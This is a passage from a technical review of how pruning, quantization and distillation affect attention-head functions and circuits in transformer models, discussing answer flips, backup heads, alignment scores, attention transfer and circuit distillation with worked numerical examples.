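They then showed attention maps from three versions of this model for one question and image. The first had full width and depth, the second had a quarter of the width, and the third had a quarter of the width and a third of the depth. In the first layer that processes the question, almost all attention heads attended to words such as "what", which indicate the type of question. Some heads in the last question layer and in the image layers focused on keywords such as "head". All three versions answered correctly.

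Yu and colleagues also observed fewer redundant heads (heads in the same layer with similar maps) in the two smaller versions. That would be likely even if the surviving heads had not changed, because eight heads form 28 pairs that could resemble each other and two heads form only one. To find out whether the heads had become more distinct, the researchers would have needed to compare the two surviving heads with the same two heads at full width. A single example also cannot show whether a head attends to "what" because of its function or because that word attracts attention in general.

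*MatFormer* (2023) describes a language model whose main design varies only the size of the MLPs. The smallest version uses the first eighth of each MLP's neurons, and all versions share the same attention weights. In the first layer, every version receives the same input, so the attention maps are identical. The first MLP's output differs between versions, so from the second layer on, the same query and key matrices process different inputs and the maps can differ.

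Zaccone, Trost and colleagues (2026) explain in *Prefix-LM* how narrowing a layer can change its outputs even when the remaining weights stay the same. Suppose a full-size layer computes one output as 2x₁ + 3x₂, and a narrower version lacks x₂. If x₁ and x₂ are both 1, the full-size layer outputs 5 and the narrower one outputs 2. They tried to remove such differences in a small image classifier by penalizing any mismatch during training between the values that its different widths shared. The mismatch remained and accumulated from layer to layer. The classifier had no attention heads, but the same arithmetic applies to the inputs of queries and keys.

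*MatFormer* provides indirect evidence that the internal differences between its model sizes are moderate. In one test, the smallest version drafted text and the largest checked it, which is faster than having the largest write everything. Letting the two share stored keys and values raised the speed-up from 1.14 to 1.16 times on one dataset and from 1.11 to 1.14 times on another. If the small version had been unable to use the large one's keys and values, its drafts would have become worse and the speed-up would probably have fallen. But sharing also saves work, which could have hidden a modest loss of draft quality. *MatFormer* measures agreement between sizes by comparing their outputs, which cannot show whether particular heads kept their functions.

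Zaccone and colleagues' own design removes the differences. They divide the residual stream and the heads into ordered groups, and each group can read only from itself and earlier groups, so adding a later group cannot change anything an earlier one computes. Every head in the narrow version has exactly the same attention map, and copies the same information, as it does at full width. In their experiments, restricting the connections in this way raised the loss on new text by about 5% compared with an ordinary model of the same size and training. *ShellElastic* (2026) uses a similar structure.

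In this design, pruning can't damage the input to a surviving head. But a head's effect on the answer can still change with width, because the model's final scores are a sum over the groups, and a later group can outweigh an earlier one. Suppose an induction head in the first group raises the right token's score by 2 relative to a wrong one, and heads in the second group lower it by 3. The narrow model then gives the right token a higher score than the wrong one, while the wide model gives it a lower score, even though the induction head does the same thing in both.

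Nvidia has built much larger nested models. *Nemotron Elastic* (Taghibakhshi, Sreenivas and colleagues, 2025) nests 9B and 6B versions inside a 12B model, and *Star Elastic* (Taghibakhshi, Cai and colleagues, 2026) nests 23B and 12B versions inside a 30B one. Both methods rank heads by the size of their activity and train the smaller versions to match the parent's outputs, so neither directly trains heads to keep their functions. The models also combine attention with Mamba layers, which carry information forward in a running summary of the text. A function could move from a head into one of these layers, and comparing attention maps would not detect it there.

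### Circuits in separately trained models

Models of different sizes, each trained from scratch, can serve as a baseline. If the small models develop the same head functions as the large ones, finding those functions in a pruned and retrained model doesn't show that pruning preserved them.

Little is known about how closely circuits match between models of different sizes in the same family. The IOI heads that Wang and colleagues found in GPT-2 medium only partly resemble those in GPT-2 small, so the circuit's general form may be more stable than the individual functions within it.

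*Order-Level Attention Similarity Across Language Models* (2025) offers a way to compare attention in models of different depths. It starts from attention rollout, which multiplies the maps of successive layers to estimate how information flows between tokens through the whole model. Rollout looks much the same for different texts because attention sinks dominate it, so the paper separates it by the number of attention steps. For two layers with maps A₁ and A₂, leaving out scaling factors, the separation is

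(I + A₂)(I + A₁) = I + (A₁ + A₂) + A₂A₁

Here, *I* stands for information that stays at its own token. The middle term covers one step of attention, and the last covers two, as in induction. The paper reports that these components are similar across separately trained models. But each component is a sum over many routes, so similar totals could come from different circuits. For example, a 12-layer model has 66 pairs of layers that could carry out a two-step function, compared with 15 in a 6-layer model.

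### Testing head functions on a grid

None of these comparisons measures head functions across a grid of widths and depths, as the question requires. Yu and colleagues' model comes closest in design, with 16 possible combinations of four widths and four depths, but they discarded the six widest and shallowest because those performed poorly for the compute they needed. That left no full-width model with fewer layers to compare with the narrow, deep ones.

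GPT-2 small would be a practical parent for such a study because its heads are well studied. The grid could combine 3, 6, 9 or 12 layers with 3, 6, 9 or 12 heads per layer, cutting the MLP neurons in the same proportion as the heads and leaving the width of the residual stream unchanged. Halving the heads and neurons in all 12 layers removes about 42 million weights, as does removing six whole layers. The grid contains six such pairs of equal size, each with a narrow, deep model and a wide, shallow one.

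Researchers would test every model for functions with different numbers of steps. They would use repeated random tokens to find previous-token and induction heads. For IOI, they would force attention to a name to see which name movers still copy it, and use patching to see whether the earlier steps still influence those heads. Running these tests immediately after pruning and at intervals during retraining would separate functions that survived pruning from those that retraining rebuilt. Repeating the procedure with several selections of heads and layers would show how much the results depend on the selection. Training models of the same shapes from random weights would show which functions develop without a parent.

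If the argument from the residual stream is right, the two models in each pair should keep one-step functions about equally well. The narrower model should do better than the shallower one on induction, and its advantage should be larger on the longest IOI route. Retraining should close the gap first for functions that need few steps. Retraining could never restore the four-step route in a three-layer model, although such a model might learn a shorter one. If retraining instead closed the gaps equally for all functions that fit into the remaining layers, the number of layers would matter mainly as a hard limit, and cutting depth would be no worse for the internals than cutting width until it reached that limit.

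Training all 15 smaller models once would take only about three weeks on eight GPUs, if each took as long to train as Li and colleagues' six-layer GPT-2.

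## What does preserved accuracy show about internal behaviour?

A compressed model can match its parent's accuracy while giving different answers, because accuracy measures only how many answers are right. Even when the two models give the same answers, they can compute them differently.

### Equal scores, different answers

Much of the evidence on changed answers comes from quantization, which stores each weight in fewer bits, such as 4 instead of 16, and leaves every attention head in place. In *Accuracy is Not All You Need*, Dutta, Kwatra and colleagues (2024) compared quantized chat models with their 16-bit originals on seven tasks. Accuracy changed by at most 2%, but up to 13.6% of answers changed from right to wrong or wrong to right, which the researchers call flips.

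The gains nearly cancel the losses, which is surprising because a question with four options has three wrong answers and only one right one. Dutta and colleagues explain this by the margin in probability between the model's top two options. On the knowledge test MMLU, Llama 2 70B had an average margin of 0.758 when it was right and 0.434 when it was wrong. A small disturbance therefore changes wrong answers more often than right ones. With one 4-bit method, 5.0% of the model's right answers changed, compared with 13.2% of its wrong ones.

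Suppose such a model gets 600 of 1,000 questions right before compression. Compression then makes 30 of the right answers wrong and changes 53 of the wrong answers to a different option. If a third of those 53 become right, the model gains 18 right answers and its accuracy falls by only 1.2 percentage points, although 48 answers have switched between right and wrong. If half become right, it gains 26 and its accuracy falls by only 0.4 points, although 56 answers have switched.

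Removing layers has a similar effect. When Dutta and colleagues dropped the last layers of Llama 2 13B one by one, MMLU accuracy changed only modestly, but the number of flips rose almost linearly.

Singh (2026), in *Certifying Compressed Language Models*, looked for the same pattern in 1,707 public evaluations, each comparing a compressed model with its original on the same questions. The two models had exactly the same accuracy in 145 evaluations, but in all but 17 of these, some answers had changed between right and wrong. The median share of answers that changed this way across the 145 was 7.2%.

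The most extreme case was a quantized 7-billion-parameter model on one MMLU subject with 198 questions. Compression broke 34 right answers (17.17%) and healed 34 wrong ones (17.17%):

change in accuracy = (34 − 34) / 198 = 0

share of items that flipped = (34 + 34) / 198 = 34.3%

An exact tie is not remarkable on a test this small. If each of the 68 flips were equally likely to go either way, they would split evenly about 10% of the time. Nor do 198 questions establish that the two models are equally accurate in general. To show that two accuracies differ by less than a margin m, Singh calculates that a test needs about

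n = d · (2.49 / m)²

questions, where d is the share of items that flip and 2.49 reflects conventional error rates. With d = 0.343 and a margin of two percentage points, n is about 5,300. Even with 7.2% of items flipping, it is about 1,100.

The cancellation also appears in a much larger test. Blagojevich and Sunderland (2026), in *The Noise Floor of a Quantization Comparison*, gave 31,275 questions to a 27-billion-parameter model and its 4-bit version. The 4-bit version got only six fewer right, although 436 answers had become wrong, 430 had become right, and 134 had changed from one wrong option to another.

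### Changes that have nothing to do with compression

Some answers change even without compression. Computers round the result of each addition, so the order of the additions slightly affects the total, and that order can depend on how many questions the model processes at once. If two options are nearly tied, rounding can change which one the model picks. In a test of Qwen3-4B reported in *Factorized Context Attention* (2026), processing questions eight at a time instead of one at a time changed up to 6 of 225 answers. Repeating a run with the same grouping gave exactly the same results.

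Any study of flips needs to know how many would occur anyway, which researchers call the noise floor. Blagojevich and Sunderland measured it on 2,400 questions for two models that choose from a fixed list of options:

| Change | Answers changed, 9B model | Answers changed, 27B model |
|---|---|---|
| Restarting the uncompressed model | 0% | 0% to 0.17% |
| Running the uncompressed model with other software or batch sizes | 0.25% to 0.42% | 0.54% to 0.67% |
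| 8-bit quantization | 0.88% to 2.12% | 1.04% to 1.62% |
| 4-bit quantization | 5.79% | 3.50% to 5.67% |

Most of the changes under 4-bit quantization are therefore real effects of compression. But the noise floor varies between models, and even between versions of the same model. Restarting one 4-bit version of the 27B model changed up to 0.92% of its answers. Singh's audit required identical prompts but not identical software, so part of its 7.2% could be this kind of noise.

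Flips above the noise floor show that a model's behavior changed, but not whether its internal mechanisms did. In the 9B model, the original gave its top option a probability below 0.7 on 16% of the full test's questions, and those questions accounted for 86% of the flips in one 4-bit version. A slight loss of precision would change many of these uncertain answers even if every attention head kept its function. Conversely, a compressed model with no flips could have replaced one mechanism with another that gives the same answers on the test.

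### Inputs outside the test

Two mechanisms that give the same answers to familiar questions may differ on unfamiliar ones. Khan and Tiwari (2026), in *Sirius-Tiamat*, removed layers from Laya, a 28-layer encoder that chooses among named options. They counted how many of its decisions changed on questions that resembled its training data and on questions from public benchmarks.

| Version of Laya | Familiar questions | Benchmark questions |
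|---|---|---|
| Uncompressed, run again | 0% | 0% |
| Top 6 layers removed | 0.9% | 9.1% |
| Top 12 layers removed | 44% | 62% |
| Top 12 layers removed, then distilled | 9% | 45% |

Distillation repaired most of the damage on familiar questions but much less of it on unfamiliar ones. A developer who tested only on familiar questions would have thought the student much closer to its parent than it was. The benchmark figures probably exaggerate the contrast, because Laya scores close to chance on the benchmark questions and many of its decisions there must be near ties.

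Bhaskar, Friedman and Chen (2024), in *The Heuristic Core*, connect this problem to particular attention heads. They fine-tuned BERT on MNLI, the sentence-inference task, and then searched for sub-networks that made the same predictions as the whole model. They froze the weights, so the search could only choose which components to keep. They ran it 12 times with different random seeds, each time removing half of the heads and MLPs. (In practice, the search removed only heads.)

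All 12 sub-networks came within about three percentage points of the full model's accuracy on MNLI. The researchers then tested them on sentences designed to make shortcuts fail. For example, "If the artist slept, the actor ran" does not imply "The actor ran", but a model that treats every clause in a sentence as implied by it will get this wrong. The sub-networks' accuracy on sentences of this type ranged from 4.1% to 50.2%.

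They also failed in different ways:

| Sentence type | Sub-network 5 | Sub-network 8 |
|---|---|---|
| "If the artist slept, the actor ran" → "The actor ran" | 50.2% | 18.0% |
| "The doctor advised the president" → "The president advised the doctor" | 19.5% | 41.4% |

Since the weights were the same in every sub-network, these differences can only come from which heads remained. MNLI accuracy barely reflected them. Prasanna and colleagues had found that many different sets of BERT's heads suffice for a task after retraining, and this experiment shows that such sets can behave differently elsewhere.

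Nine heads appeared in all 12 sub-networks and also in 12 smaller ones with 70% of the components removed. The smaller sub-networks still scored 74% to 76% on MNLI but failed almost completely on the sentences where shortcuts give the wrong answer. The nine shared heads tend to attend to words that occur in both sentences. Bhaskar and colleagues conclude that these heads compute simple features that other heads build on to produce better predictions. Removing the nine heads from the full model also greatly reduced its accuracy on the difficult sentences, which supports this conclusion.

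Pruning for accuracy on ordinary examples could therefore keep the heads that implement a shortcut and remove the ones that correct it. The surviving heads would have recognizable functions, and their attention maps could closely match the originals, but the model would have lost the heads that made it reliable.

### Damage that the rest of the model hides

Outputs can also stay the same because other components offset the damage. When Wang and colleagues removed all three name movers from GPT-2 small, its preference for the right name fell by only 5%. *When Bigger Becomes Brittle* breaks this kind of repair into parts, using the IOI task and six Pythia models with 410 million to 12 billion parameters.

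The study damages heads that retrieve the right name, a group that would include name movers, and compares the contribution they lose with the fall in the model's logit difference:

fall in logit difference = lost contribution − released suppression − backup response − normalization

Released suppression comes from heads like GPT-2's negative name movers, which lower the score of the name the model is about to output. Suppose the name movers add 3.0 to the logit difference and a suppressing head subtracts a third of whatever they add, leaving a total of 2.0. If compression cuts the name movers' contribution to 2.4, the suppressing head subtracts only 0.8 and the total is 1.6. The name movers' contribution fell by 0.6 but the total fell by only 0.4, even though no other head took over their function.

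The backup response is the net change in what all the other heads and MLPs contribute. The last term covers the rescaling step before the output, which usually matters less.

The smallest and largest models responded very differently to the same amount of damage:

| | Pythia-410M | Pythia-12B |
|---|---|---|
| Original logit difference | 4.31 | 4.32 |
| Contribution lost by the damaged heads | 0.50 | 0.50 |
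| Offset by released suppression | about 0.37 | about 0.05 |
| Offset in total | about 0.55 | about 0.12 |
| Fall in logit difference | about −0.05 | about 0.38 |

The smaller model's confidence in the right name ended up slightly higher. It had much more suppression to remove, about 1.1 logits when intact, compared with 0.2 in the larger model.

Models show the same kind of repair after quantization. Storing the weights of ten retrieval heads in Pythia-410M in 4 bits with deliberately poor settings reduced the heads' contribution to the logit difference by 1.70, but the logit difference itself fell by only 0.54. With better settings, the share of the damage that reached the output rose from 55% in the smallest model to 91% in the largest, though it did not rise steadily with model size.

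A larger model's logit difference is therefore a better guide than its accuracy to how well these heads work. A fall in logit difference from 4.32 to 3.94 only lowers the odds in favor of the right name from about 75 to 1 to about 51 to 1, so the model would still choose the right name on nearly every prompt.

The term "backup head" may itself be misleading. Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, argue that many apparent backups do not switch on when another component fails. They varied the strength of an important component's signal in small steps and found that many later components responded along a straight line:

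contribution = own + γλ

Here λ is 1 in the intact model, 0 when the signal no longer favors either answer, and −1 when the signal is reversed. "Own" is what the later component contributes when λ is 0, and γ is fixed. If own is 0.5 and γ is −0.8, the component contributes −0.3 in the intact model and +0.5 once the signal is gone. The component follows the same rule in both cases, and it already opposes the signal in the intact model. But an ordinary ablation measures only these two points, so the component looks like a backup that turns on when the signal is lost.

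In GPT-2 small's IOI circuit, seven of the ten heads this method could test followed such a line, all with a negative γ. The other three may work differently. The repair is still real, since preventing selected heads from adjusting in Pythia-12B raised the harm from 0.58 to 0.88 logits in a test with somewhat heavier damage.

All of these measurements show only the model's immediate response, and recovery training could add new ways to compensate.

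### High similarity scores in models that fail

A direct comparison of the two models' components might seem to avoid these problems. Haskins and Adams designed their alignment score for this purpose. It rises when matched components have similar activity and similar importance for the task. For each pair of models, they also report the mean of the two logit differences and the gap between them, from which each model's own value follows:

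higher value = mean + gap / 2

lower value = mean − gap / 2

On IOI, the logit differences of GPT-2 and DistilGPT-2 have a mean of 1.31 and a gap of 3.70. Adding half the gap to the mean gives 3.16 for GPT-2, the teacher, and subtracting it gives −0.54 for DistilGPT-2, the student. The same calculation gives the other values below, and Haskins and Adams's separate measurements show which value belongs to which model.

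| Task | Models | Alignment | Teacher | Student |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Factual questions | Llama 3.1 8B and Minitron 4B | 0.98 | 3.24 | 2.53 |
| Sequence of digits | Llama 3.1 8B and Minitron 4B | 0.98 | 4.18 | 4.87 |
| Sequence of digits | GPT-2 and DistilGPT-2 | 0.95 | 6.12 | 3.92 |
| Sequence of number words | GPT-2 and DistilGPT-2 | 0.94 | 3.85 | −1.68 |
| IOI | GPT-2 and DistilGPT-2 | 0.92 | 3.16 | −0.54 |
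| Sequence of digits | BERT and DistilBERT | 0.89 | 0.72 | −0.17 |
| IOI | BERT and DistilBERT | 0.88 | 3.15 | 1.35 |
| Sequence of number words | BERT and DistilBERT | 0.84 | −0.08 | −0.73 |
| Sequence of digits | GPT-2 and DistilBERT (unrelated) | 0.77 | 6.12 | −0.17 |

DistilGPT-2 ranks the wrong answer above the right one on both number words and IOI, yet its alignment scores on those tasks are 0.94 and 0.92. DistilBERT usually ranks the right name higher on IOI, but its alignment score there is only 0.88. A high alignment score therefore does not show that a function works, and a student that can do a task may score lower than one that can't.

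Haskins and Adams see the mismatch as a strength, since they want to measure internal similarity separately from performance. That is reasonable in principle, because a student could keep most of a mechanism and still fail if one step is broken. But averaging over many unimportant components could also have raised the score. The published scores are consistent with both explanations.

DistilBERT and GPT-2 score 0.77, even though DistilBERT was not distilled from GPT-2, processes text in both directions and cannot do the task. This suggests that the scale is less informative than it looks. A score of 0.92 is better compared with 0.77 than with zero, although one unrelated pair on one task is a weak baseline.

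Haskins and Adams checked that the score responds to damage by adding increasing amounts of random noise to the student's activity, and alignment fell to about 0.2. But noise disturbs the whole model, whereas compression can remove a few crucial heads and leave the rest almost unchanged. A more relevant test would remove only the name movers from a copy of GPT-2 and measure its alignment with the original on IOI. If the score stayed above 0.9, it could not detect the loss of a function that depends on a few heads.

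They recommend also using alignment to choose between students, especially when the students have similar accuracy. Nobody has yet tested whether the student with the higher alignment score does better on unfamiliar inputs.

Internal measures can also get worse while outputs improve. *Perplexity Can Miss SAE Feature Damage Under Quantization* (2026) uses a sparse autoencoder trained on the original model to compare learned features before and after quantization. According to the summary in *When Bigger Becomes Brittle*, 7-bit quantization of Gemma 2 2B degraded 18.7% of the active features while perplexity improved. It is unclear whether the degradation harmed any function.

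### Simpler weights, similar computation

The structure of a pruned model's weights is an equally unreliable guide. In *Sparse but Not Simpler*, Zhang (2026) removed 70% or 90% of the individual weights from DeiT-III, a transformer that classifies images, and then retrained it. With 70% removed, the model's accuracy stayed within a few percentage points of the original's.

Pruning made the weights more modular, with the MLP units falling more clearly into groups that had strong connections within them and weak ones between them. Zhang measured modularity by comparing each model with copies whose weights had been shuffled. The measure rose from 0.27 in the original model to 0.54 with 70% of the weights removed and 1.03 with 90% removed.

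If the computation had become more modular too, the model should have needed fewer components for each decision. For each of 100 image classes, Zhang searched for the smallest set of components that could reproduce the model's decisions about that class while every other component was fixed at its average activity. These sets, called circuits, contained on average 15.0% of the components in the original model and 0.57 to 0.84 percentage points more in four pruned models. Relative to their size, the pruned models' circuits overlapped as much as the original model's, or slightly more.

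The circuits seem to capture what each class depends on. In a model that Zhang pruned but did not retrain, restoring the weights removed from a class's original circuit undid most of the damage to that class. Restoring the same number of weights elsewhere helped far less.

Zhang also retrained the original model without pruning it, a control that most studies of compressed models lack. Retraining alone enlarged the circuits by 0.24 percentage points, and pruning added another 0.58. Retraining changed the measurements of single neurons, learned features and maps of important pixels about as much as pruning did. The same control would help interpret the attention patterns of the half-size BERT in *VTrans*, because its remaining heads were trained further during pruning.

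This result shows that sparser weights do not necessarily make a model's decisions simpler. It does not show that the pruned classifier kept its parent's mechanisms, because circuits of similar size can contain different components.

### What accuracy can establish

Outputs and mechanisms can survive or fail in any combination:

| | Mechanism largely kept | Mechanism damaged or lost |
|---|---|---|
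| **Outputs kept** | DistilGPT-2 on Greater-Than: 87.3% of top predictions are valid, and head 4.1 plays the part of the teacher's 9.1 | Pythia-410M on IOI: retrieval heads lose 0.5 logits of their contribution, and the output does not get worse |
| **Outputs lost** | GPT-2 without 30% of its neurons: all 26 IOI heads remain, but accuracy is 17.7% | GPT-2 without half of its heads: the name movers are gone, and IOI accuracy is 45.7% |

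The DistilGPT-2 example comes from Faumi and Sumanathilaka's study of distillation, and both GPT-2 examples come from their study of pruning. The labels are approximate. The inverted model is the GPT-2 with 30% of its neurons removed, which kept its attention heads but no longer had a working circuit. Pythia-410M lost only part of its mechanism, and the loss came from deliberate ablation rather than ordinary compression.

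There is still no well-documented case of a compressed language model that matches its parent on a task after losing the whole circuit the parent used. The closest examples are Bhaskar and colleagues' sub-networks, which kept BERT's accuracy on ordinary examples without many of the heads BERT needs for harder ones.

High accuracy supports only the conclusion that some mechanism in the compressed model suffices on the tested inputs. How much this reveals about the parent's mechanism depends on how many other mechanisms would pass the same test. Perplexity is especially weak evidence. The inverted GPT-2 had better perplexity than a model that outperformed it on IOI. Test sentences that can't be solved by shortcuts are more informative because fewer mechanisms can handle them.

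When a task clearly requires the function, low accuracy shows that the mechanism as a whole no longer works, but not whether the heads are missing or have received the wrong input.

Even a test built around a known circuit can be too easy. On Greater-Than, a model that always predicted "99" would give a valid ending for every start year not ending in 99. DistilGPT-2's 87.3% therefore doesn't show by itself that the student compares years. The evidence that it does comes from the tests of head 4.1.

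## Can compression be made to preserve head functions?

Ordinary distillation trains a student only to match its teacher's outputs, so any head function survives only as a side effect. Some researchers have instead trained the student's heads to resemble the teacher's, or have chosen which heads to prune based on what each one does. These methods often improve accuracy a little, but few of the studies checked what the heads did after compression.

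### Training a student to copy attention maps

Attention transfer adds a penalty to the training loss for differences between the teacher's and student's attention maps. One version uses the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence:

penalty = average over heads and rows of Σ pⱼ ln(pⱼ / qⱼ)

Here pⱼ and qⱼ are the weights that the teacher's and student's heads give to token j. Another version takes the mean squared difference between the two heads' scores before softmax.

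The two versions treat small weights differently. If the student gives a token a tenth of the teacher's weight, the scores before softmax differ by about 2.3, whether the teacher's weight was 0.2 or 0.0002. In the KL version, that error adds 0.46 to the sum if the teacher's weight was 0.2, but only 0.0005 if it was 0.0002. The KL penalty therefore concentrates on the tokens that the teacher attends to most, which often include an attention sink.

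In *How to Distill your BERT*, Wang, Weissweiler and colleagues (2023) compared these penalties with other distillation objectives. For each of seven language tasks, they distilled RoBERTa into a three-layer student initialized from three of the teacher's layers. They also distilled BERT into a randomly initialized six-layer student on general text, then fine-tuned it on the same tasks. The table gives average scores.

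| What the student learns to match | Three-layer student | Six-layer student |
|---|---|---|
| Outputs only | 71.8 | 79.3 |
| Residual stream at every token | 75.8 | 79.7 |
| Attention maps, squared difference | 76.5 | 81.3 |
| Attention maps, KL | 77.0 | 78.4 |
| Attention maps and relations between value vectors, KL | 77.5 | 80.0 |

Attention transfer did best overall, although the KL version alone did worse than ordinary distillation for the six-layer student. Adding the value vectors, which attention maps don't include, helped both students.

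Scores with attention transfer also depended least on which teacher layers the student started from. Ordinary distillation scored 71.8 when the three-layer student started from layers 4, 8 and 12 (counted from one), and 79.4 when it started from layers 1, 2 and 3. The second score is higher than any attention objective achieved from layers 4, 8 and 12, so switching to layers 1, 2 and 3 helped more than adding attention transfer. Changing the starting layers changed only the initial weights in ordinary distillation, but in attention transfer it also changed the target, because the three-layer students learned from the attention maps of the same teacher layers they had started from.

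A student with fewer layers than its teacher needs a rule for pairing its layers with the teacher's. For the six-layer student, Wang, Weissweiler and colleagues matched only the last layer, because matching more brought no improvement. *CompoDistill* (2025), which applies attention transfer to models that process images and text, compares three rules. One pairs the student's layers with evenly spaced teacher layers. Another pairs each student layer with the teacher layer whose attention maps are most similar, while keeping the layers in order. The third, which matches groups of layers, worked best.

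However, *Revisiting Intermediate-Layer Matching in Knowledge Distillation* (2025) reports that, in experiments on six tasks and three architectures, matching intermediate layers generally helped but the choice of layers made little difference. If a student benefits about equally from quite different layer pairings, the benefit probably doesn't come from moving a particular function to a particular layer. All three studies measured task performance, which doesn't show whether the students' heads did the same things as their teachers'.

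### Merging two maps into one

These penalties compare heads one to one, so they need a teacher and student with the same number of heads per layer. Bing, Li and Liang (2025), in *Optimizing Knowledge Distillation in Transformers*, remove this requirement by combining two teacher maps, A₁ and A₂, into one target for a single student head:

A = a·A₁ + (1 − a)·A₂

They choose a so that the combined map changes the two heads' joint output as little as possible. Let X₁ and X₂ hold what each head would copy from each token. The aim is to minimize

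‖A(X₁ + X₂) − (A₁X₁ + A₂X₂)‖²

Writing D for A₁ − A₂, the best value is

a = ⟨D(X₁ + X₂), DX₁⟩ / ‖D(X₁ + X₂)‖²

where ⟨ , ⟩ multiplies matching entries and adds the results. (The paper prints a slightly different formula, which does not follow from the stated aim and is probably a misprint.) Bing and colleagues recalculate a for every text and every pair of heads.

Suppose one head attends only to token 1 and copies its color, while another attends only to token 2 and copies its shape. Let +1 stand for red or a circle, −1 for blue or a square, and 0 for no information. In both cases below, the two heads together write "red" and "square", or (+1, −1), and the best a is 0.5.

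| Token 1 | Token 2 | Output of the two heads | Output with the merged map |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red, no shape: (+1, 0) | Square, no color: (0, −1) | (+1, −1) | (+0.5, −0.5) |
| Red circle: (+1, +1) | Blue square: (−1, −1) | (+1, −1) | (0, 0) |

In the first case, the merged map carries the right information at half strength, which the student can correct by doubling its output weights. In the second, red cancels blue and the circle cancels the square. No other value of a would work, because the merged output is always (2a − 1, 2a − 1) and the two numbers need opposite signs. A single map can attend to both tokens, but it cannot take the color from one and the shape from the other.

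Merging loses nothing when both heads attend to the same tokens, so it works best on near-duplicate heads. By default, the method merges heads with neighboring numbers, which is arbitrary. When Bing and colleagues merged the most similar heads instead, scores on five sets of instructions stayed the same or rose by up to 0.5 points.

In their main language experiments, they distilled GPT-2 XL, which has 25 heads per layer, into students with 12, 16 or 20. They scored answers from 0 to 100 by their overlap with reference answers. On the main test set, adding merged maps to an existing distillation method raised the students' scores from 24.6 to 24.8, from 25.4 to 26.2, and from 26.4 to 26.5. Distilling a 13-billion-parameter Llama model into a 7-billion-parameter one gave a similar gain, from 28.9 to 29.1.

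For an image generator, Bing and colleagues measured FID, the distance between the statistics of generated and real images, where lower is better. Ordinary distillation gave an FID of 38.73, and adding merged maps lowered it to 36.95. Copying randomly selected teacher heads raised it to 40.03, which was worse than using no maps. Bing and colleagues suggest that students learn from the maps to connect distant tokens, but they tested only outputs, so the students could have gained from the training signal without keeping any particular head's function.

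### Circuit Distillation

Wadhwa and colleagues went further in both what they trained heads to do and how they tested the result. They used Llama 3 8B as the teacher and the 1B and 3B models as students. The tasks were entity tracking, in which a model reads which object is in which box and must name the contents of one, and theory of mind, in which it must infer what a character believes. For entity tracking, they first fine-tuned the teacher on arithmetic, because earlier work had found that this strengthens the relevant circuit. For theory of mind, they first fine-tuned it on general instructions.

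The method has three steps:

1. Use patching or ablation to find the teacher heads that matter for the task.
2. Match them with student heads by the effect of ablating each one.
3. Train the student on the teacher's answers while also rewarding each matched pair for representing the same inputs alike.

The loss in the last step is

loss = answer loss + 0.5 · Σ (1 − CKA)

where the sum runs over the matched pairs and CKA compares the two heads' outputs at the last token. Training updates only the weights of the student's circuit heads, 11% to 15% of all its heads. The teacher scores 0.85 on entity tracking and 0.76 on theory of mind, and the students score as follows.

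| Training | Entity tracking, 1B | Entity tracking, 3B | Theory of mind, 1B | Theory of mind, 3B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.68 | 0.72 | 0.55 | 0.58 |
| Whole model, answers only | 0.75 | 0.78 | 0.60 | 0.63 |
| Whole model, teacher's probabilities | 0.76 | 0.78 | 0.61 | 0.63 |
| Circuit heads, answers only | 0.73 | 0.77 | 0.59 | 0.62 |
| Circuit heads, answers and whole-layer CKA | 0.74 | 0.79 | 0.59 | 0.63 |
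| Circuit heads, answers and matched-head CKA | 0.77 | 0.82 | 0.64 | 0.65 |
| Circuit heads, matched-head CKA only | 0.68 | 0.73 | 0.52 | 0.55 |
| Circuit heads, answers and CKA with random pairs | 0.58 | 0.63 | 0.49 | 0.49 |

Matched heads gave the best results in every column, and random pairs left the students worse than no training. The pairing clearly mattered here, unlike in the studies that matched whole layers. Training for similarity alone, without the answers, did little for entity tracking and made theory of mind worse.

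Wadhwa and colleagues then tested whether the 1B student had acquired the teacher's mechanism for entity tracking, using new prompts.

| Measure | Before training | Circuit heads, answers only | Answers and matched-head CKA |
|---|---|---|---|
| CKA with matched teacher heads | 0.37 | 0.41 | 0.71 |
| Attention to the correct object | 0.37 | 0.44 | 0.56 |
| Correlation between the heads' causal effects and those of their matches | 0.18 | 0.27 | 0.55 |

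The first row is weak evidence because training directly rewarded a higher CKA. Training did not directly reward the attention pattern in the second row, but that row covers only three pairs, chosen because both heads in each pair already had large effects. The third row is the strongest evidence because it covers all 34 pairs and uses patching to measure how much each head affects the answer. The correlation of 0.55 means that heads that matter more in the teacher tend to have matches that matter more in the student, with many exceptions.

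This is better evidence of a shared mechanism than accuracy alone. But the student already had a weak version of the ability, which the method strengthened, so the experiment does not show that the method can preserve a function through pruning. The method also needs a known circuit for each function. The tests covered only the two trained tasks, so the retrained heads may have become worse at other tasks.

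### Pruning with function in mind

Pruning could also preserve functions if it kept one head for each kind of behavior. Livertovsky, Somin and Singer (2026) tried this on BERT in *Complementary Attention Head Pruning for Efficient Transformers*. They measured how each head's attention map differed between texts with different labels, such as positive and negative reviews. They then grouped heads with similar differences and kept the head in each group with the highest gradient-based importance score, making sure that every layer kept at least one head. Finally, they fine-tuned the smaller model.

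The method generally preserved accuracy well. With about 15% of its heads left, the large version of BERT scored 53.3% on a five-way sentiment task, compared with 56.8% for the full model and 52.2% for the strongest competing method. On MNLI, that competing method did slightly better at a similar size, scoring 84.5% against 84.0%. Two other methods did much worse, but the researchers did not fine-tune those models after pruning, so that gap is weak evidence on whether variety helps.

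The grouping also misses important functions. A head that always attends to the previous token has nearly the same map for positive and negative reviews, and so does a head that always attends to the first token. The method would therefore tend to put both heads in one group and remove one, even though they do quite different things. Livertovsky and colleagues measured only accuracy and which heads remained. In one comparison on the smaller version of BERT, their method and the strongest competitor each kept 26 of 144 heads but shared only 11, which again suggests that many different sets of heads can support one task.

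Another approach is to trace the model's output back to the weights that produced it. Hatefi, Dreyer and colleagues (2025), in *Attribution-guided Pruning for Compression, Circuit Discovery, and Targeted Correction in LLMs*, use layer-wise relevance propagation, which starts with the output score and divides each unit's relevance among its inputs in proportion to what they contributed. If a unit has a relevance of 8 and its two inputs contributed 3 and 1, they receive 6 and 2. The pruning method averages each weight's relevance over a set of texts and removes the weights with the lowest averages.

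Removing half of Llama 3 8B's weights by relevance, without retraining, lowered its average accuracy from 63.9% to 55.2%. Accuracy was 57.1% with Wanda, a simpler method, and 38.8% with magnitude pruning. Relevance worked better for isolating a single task. On IOI prompts in a 125-million-parameter OPT model, Hatefi and colleagues could remove more weights with relevance than with Wanda before accuracy fell. But they judged these circuits by accuracy too, and did not check whether heads such as name movers or S-inhibition heads remained.

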